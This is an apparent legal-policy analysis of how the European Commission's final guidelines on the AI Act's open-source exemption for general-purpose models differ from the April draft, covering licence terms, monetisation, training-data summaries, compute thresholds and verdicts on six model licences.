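The Commission relaxed the rules on payment. A company that sold a hospital an optional support contract would not have qualified for the exemption under the April draft, but it does under the final text. The exception for microenterprises also seems wider. In April it covered support, other services and personal data, while the final version covers monetisation in general.

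The Commission made the rules on personal data stricter in one respect and looser in another. It removed compatibility and interoperability from the permitted purposes, leaving only security, and added that the provider may not gain from the processing. A developer that requires an email address before every download, to tell people about compatible updates, could have defended this in April but no longer can. However, the Commission considers whether people have to give up data to get or use the model, whereas the AI Office had considered any use of data collected from the model or its accompanying services. A developer that offers free weights and uses conversations from its optional chatbot for marketing would therefore have lost the exemption in April but probably keeps it now.

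*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, highlights the allowance for safety terms and the more practical guidance on monetisation. The Commission also raised the compute threshold for a GPAI model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which may help small open developers more than either of those changes. The reference model with 3.8 billion parameters would have exceeded the April threshold but falls below the new one.

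The final guidelines loosened the rules even more for people who adapt open models. The AI Office's April draft set the threshold for modifications at a fixed 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final guidelines changed it to a third of the original model's compute, although Orrick treats the threshold as unchanged. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the change raises the threshold from about 63 billion tokens of further training to about 5 trillion, an 80-fold increase. A company that trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of Polish text would have become a provider under the draft, but normally would not under the final guidelines.

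The table compares these changes with what people asked for. A match does not show that a request caused a change, and some requests contradicted each other.

| Request | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: count only revenue from outside the licence as monetisation | Model and associated services must be free | Optional paid services allowed; compulsory payment and exclusive paid hosting count as monetisation |
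| Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, AFME and Microsoft: no exemption for restrictive licences | General rule without examples | Four examples of disqualifying terms, including user thresholds |
| DIGITALEUROPE: accept responsible-use clauses; Microsoft: reject RAIL | Only attribution and share-alike conditions | Specific, proportionate safety terms also allowed |
| Maris: a definition that covers training data and code | Neither required | Neither required |
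| AFME: use the Cyber Resilience Act's definition | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| BSA: replace compute thresholds with a test of capabilities | GPAI model presumed above 10^22 FLOP | Compute kept as an indicative test, at 10^23 FLOP |
| No request in the works above: personal data | Use allowed for security, compatibility or interoperability | Required data allowed for security only, without gain |

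## Where the readings conflict, tested on actual licences

Between April and July 2025, the Commission added an allowance for safety terms but kept a general rule that seems to forbid such terms. A developer whose licence bans certain uses has to decide which paragraph to rely on. Payment, training data and the value of the exemption are also in dispute, mostly because the guidelines differ from the Act's recitals or from other definitions of open source.

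### Can a licence forbid dangerous uses?

In paragraph 80, the European Commission says licences should allow use "without any restrictions" besides attribution and a duty to distribute the model on the same or comparable terms. In paragraph 84, it lets licensors forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk. A licence whose only other restriction is a ban on designing nerve agents therefore violates paragraph 80 as written but satisfies paragraph 84.

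The strict reading is defensible, because Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows usage and has no exception for safety. But if paragraph 80 had no exceptions, the sentence on safety terms in paragraph 84 would have no effect, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a text pointless.

The conflict is harder to resolve for modified versions. Under paragraph 82, someone who adapts a model should be able to release the result on different terms, even closed ones, subject only to the restrictions that paragraph 80 accepts. Paragraph 82 does not mention paragraph 84. Read literally, it lets a company fine-tune the model, delete the ban on nerve agents and publish the result, which would leave the ban with little effect. A licence that prevented this would not qualify for the exemption. The licensor could argue that keeping the ban counts as "same or comparable terms". That probably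 works for a share-alike licence, but less clearly for a permissive one in which only the ban carries over.

The Commission could resolve most of these conflicts by adding a cross-reference in paragraph 82 and one example of an acceptable term. Until it does, a provider whose licence contains a narrow ban faces little risk from the Commission, which enforces the Act according to its own reading, but the Court of Justice would start from the article itself, which has no safety exception.

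### Payment, and how far a recital can go

The payment condition comes from recital 103, not from Article 53(2), so a provider that sells services around an Apache-licensed model could argue that it has met every condition in the article. The Court held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody may rely on a recital to depart from an act's provisions.

The Commission can reply that it is using the recital to interpret "free and open-source licence", which the article does not define. This argument is convincing where people must pay for the model itself, because a licence hardly allows access if access costs money. It is weaker where the provider earns money from something else and does not restrict users' rights.

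The guidelines also depart from recital 103, in both directions. The recital says that a provider can monetise a component "including through the provision of technical support or other services", and makes no exception for optional support. In paragraph 85, the European Commission summarises the recital as ruling out only compensation required in exchange for access, use, modification and distribution. That summary is narrower than the recital's wording and allows the Commission to accept optional paid services in paragraph 88.

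The Commission's guidelines are stricter than Recital 103 about personal data that people must hand over. Suppose a model's software will not run unless it sends back reports that identify the user, and the developer uses them only to fix problems with certain graphics chips. Recital 103 allows the use of personal data to improve compatibility, but paragraph 87 of the guidelines allows processing only for the model's security, so the developer would lose the exemption.

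A court case is more likely to test the strict part of the guidelines than the lenient part. A provider that the Commission fines over its use of compatibility data has a strong reason to appeal and can point out that the Commission went beyond both the article and the recital. Providers that benefit from the lenient rule on support won't challenge it. A downstream company could complain to the AI Office that a provider with a large support business doesn't qualify for the exemption, but it would be asking the Office to reject the Commission's published view.

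### Premium versions and dual licensing

The Commission forbids dual licensing in paragraph 86 and allows premium versions in paragraph 88. The two can look alike to a customer, who sees a free model and a better paid option.

Dual licensing and premium versions differ in what the customer pays for. Under dual licensing, a bank and a university download the same weights, but the bank pays for permission to use them commercially. With a premium version, the bank may already use the free model commercially at any scale, and it pays for a different product. One test is whether the bank could keep using the free model if the provider withdrew the paid offer. If it could, the offer was optional.

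This test doesn't settle the matter when both versions come from the same large training run, because the Commission treats them as one model. Suppose a company publishes an early version under Apache 2.0 and sells a version with more fine-tuning. If the two are one model, a critic could say that the company has not published the weights of the model it sells. If the Commission assessed each version separately, the free one would keep the exemption and the company would have to document the premium one. Separate assessment fits paragraph 88 better, since the Commission would hardly permit premium versions and then withdraw the exemption because of them. But it would save the company little work, because much of the premium version's documentation would describe the shared training run.

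### Is a release without its training data transparent enough?

Critics object that developers who withhold their training data should not get relief from transparency duties. But the Act still requires these developers to publish a summary of that data, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how well the summary can substitute for the data.

The Commission's mandatory template for summarising training data has three parts, according to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models*: general information, a list of data sources, and how the provider processed the data. The provider must distinguish public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. For scraped material, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. It must publish the summary no later than the model,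 on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on further data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

If a developer scraped two million domains, the summary would list about 200,000 of them. A large newspaper could probably find out whether the developer took its articles, but a small blog might not. A researcher could not rebuild the dataset from the list, or check whether the model had seen the answers to a test. The summary therefore falls well short of the Open Source AI Definition, which requires a description detailed enough for others to replicate the work. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many providers had published only cursory information or none at all.

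The main argument against requiring the data, which Baker describes, is that copyright, privacy and data protection make full release impractical, so very few models would qualify. The Open Source Initiative's definition makes allowances for this, but many people think the definition doesn't go far enough. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which sets a standard for AI that counts as a public good, requires all the data to be available. If the Commission had wanted a data condition, it would have had to choose between these standards without guidance from the Act.

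Article 53(2) fairly clearly does not require a provider to publish training data. The Commission cannot add that requirement through guidelines, and the Court seems unlikely to. To change this, critics would need the legislators to amend the article.

The present rule does not always favour the developer that discloses more. GPT-NL is a Dutch language model from the research organisation TNO. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports that the project has committed to releasing its code and data openly but charges for commercial use of the model. That charge would rule out the exemption. A company that kept its code secret and published only the training summary could get the exemption by licensing its model under Apache 2.0.

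### Is the relief worth much?

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, considers the Act's open-source exemptions very limited and thinks the Act discourages people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe. She mainly discusses the separate exemption for AI systems, but her complaint also applies to models, since the duties their exemption leaves in place may be the expensive ones.

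The best evidence on the burden on developers comes from Drabczyk and Tarkowski, whose eight interviews were mostly with people building open language models in Europe. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions that matter to these teams. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. PLLUM, a group of Polish public research institutions, could have relied on Article 3 but chose Article 4 so that businesses could use its model. The German consortium SOOFI switched from Article 3 to Article 4 for similar reasons and now checks even individual data sources.

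The exemption adds to this pressure because a team must allow commercial use to be spared the documentation. A research-only licence would fit the research exception, but it fails under paragraph 83. Allowing commercial use led PLLUM and SOOFI to accept the opt-outs. Funding rules can push the same way. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM must permit commercial use as a condition of its EU funding. It relies on Article 3 but still respects opt-outs, and it went back through older web data to remove sites that had refused scraping.

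Better copyright rules might do more for these teams than a wider exemption. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave his view in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training a language model involves copying protected works. It also finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of those works, and no unreasonable prejudice to rights holders, that would justify reading the text and data mining exception more narrowly. This second finding favours developers, although rights holders could still opt out. But the opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges may not answer the questions about training, which Szpunar considers hypothetical and inadmissible.

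The exemption helps a small provider more than a company with a legal department. A three-person laboratory in Canada, for example, does not have to find a representative in the EU or keep a technical file up to date. If it has not signed the code of practice, it still has to show how it meets its remaining duties, and the European Commission suggests doing so by comparing its own measures with those in the code.

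### Have open models outgrown the exemption?

The cut-off for systemic risk, which is based on training compute, excludes fewer large open models from the exemption than their parameter counts suggest. Many of these models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The Commission's general method for estimating compute multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so parameters that a token skips add almost nothing to the total.

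Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under a third of the 10^25 threshold, not counting later training stages and any private synthetic data. Counting all one trillion parameters would wrongly give about 9.3 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from 2024, did exceed the threshold. Training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

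A successor to Kimi K2 trained on the same amount of data would reach the threshold at about 108 billion active parameters. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 could therefore fall on either side of the threshold. If a developer does not publish a model's active parameter count, its token count and the compute used after the main training run, outsiders can only estimate its total training compute.

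In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agents, but kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. The exemption probably had little to do with this decision. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave safety and capabilities as the reasons for generally not opening its most powerful models, and a company that can afford to train such models can also afford the documentation. Some still see the cut-off reflected in what companies release, and *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes Meta's choice as the split around which the exemption is built. Six weeks earlier, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Meta was undecided about opening Muse Spark 1.3.

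### Six licences

These verdicts assume that the model poses no systemic risk and that the provider publishes the required information.

| Licence | Terms that matter | Verdict | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, with an optional paid API | Anyone may use, change and sell the model | Passes | 78–82, 88 |
| Llama 4 Community License | Separate licence for the largest companies; most rights withheld from people and companies based in the EU | Fails | 79, 83 |
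| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Long list of banned uses; licensor may restrict use remotely | Unclear, probably fails | 80, 82, 84 |
| Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial | No commercial use | Fails | 83 |
| GPT-NL's dual licence | Free for research, paid for commercial use | Fails | 83, 86 |
| Modified MIT licence of Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name | Unclear, probably passes | 80, 83 |

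**Apache 2.0.** A provider can keep the exemption while charging for an API, which lets customers send requests to a copy of the model on the provider's servers, as long as people can also download the weights freely. Constantin reports that Meta released Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark, but the Commission does not count the parent model's training compute.

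**Llama 4.** Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 must ask Meta for a separate licence. A start-up that passes that threshold later does not seem to need one. The clause is therefore milder than many user thresholds, but it still falls within the Commission's example of a disqualifying term.

Meta also withholds the licence's main rights in its multimodal models, which include all the Llama 4 models, from individuals and companies based in the EU. That is hard to reconcile with a right of access for anyone interested. Meta might argue that it has not placed the models on the EU market. Clifford Chance explains that when another company builds a developer's model into a product for the EU, the developer can avoid being the provider only if it has clearly excluded distribution and use there. Meta lets people in the EU use finished products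 that contain Llama 4, so its exclusion looks incomplete.

The image generator Stable Diffusion was first released in 2022 under the **Open RAIL-M** licence. Its ban on using the model to exploit or harm minors should satisfy paragraph 84. Its bans on disparaging others and on giving medical advice are much broader, and the medical ban applies equally to a careless chatbot and a supervised hospital tool. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict use remotely if someone breaks the terms, and anyone who distributes a modified version must impose the same bans on its users. A RAIL licence with three or four narrow bans would have a better chance of qualifying for the exemption.

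**Non-commercial and dual licences.** The Creative Commons licence fails on the Commission's first example of a disqualifying term. TNO charges for GPT-NL because it wants commercial licences to pay for further development. The project also assumes that Dutch competition law would not let it put a publicly funded model on the market for free. The Commission makes no exception for either reason.

**Kimi K2.** Moonshot added one condition to the ordinary MIT licence. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This is a form of attribution, and nobody has to pay or ask permission. But the Commission rejects "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", and the display gives Moonshot free advertising. The licence probably passes, because the Commission's example of such a restriction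 is a duty to obtain another licence, which is a much heavier burden. Moonshot could remove the doubt about scale by requiring everyone to display the name, although that would burden more people.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office had made no decision on the exemption or on an open-weight model by early December 2026, so nobody has tested these verdicts in practice.

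The Office began with duties that open-source providers still have. In August it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them, so it is unclear how many release open models. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

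The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter concerns the most advanced models, which cannot get the exemption. For now, the AI Office seems more likely to contact an open-source provider about a missing training summary than about the wording of its licence.
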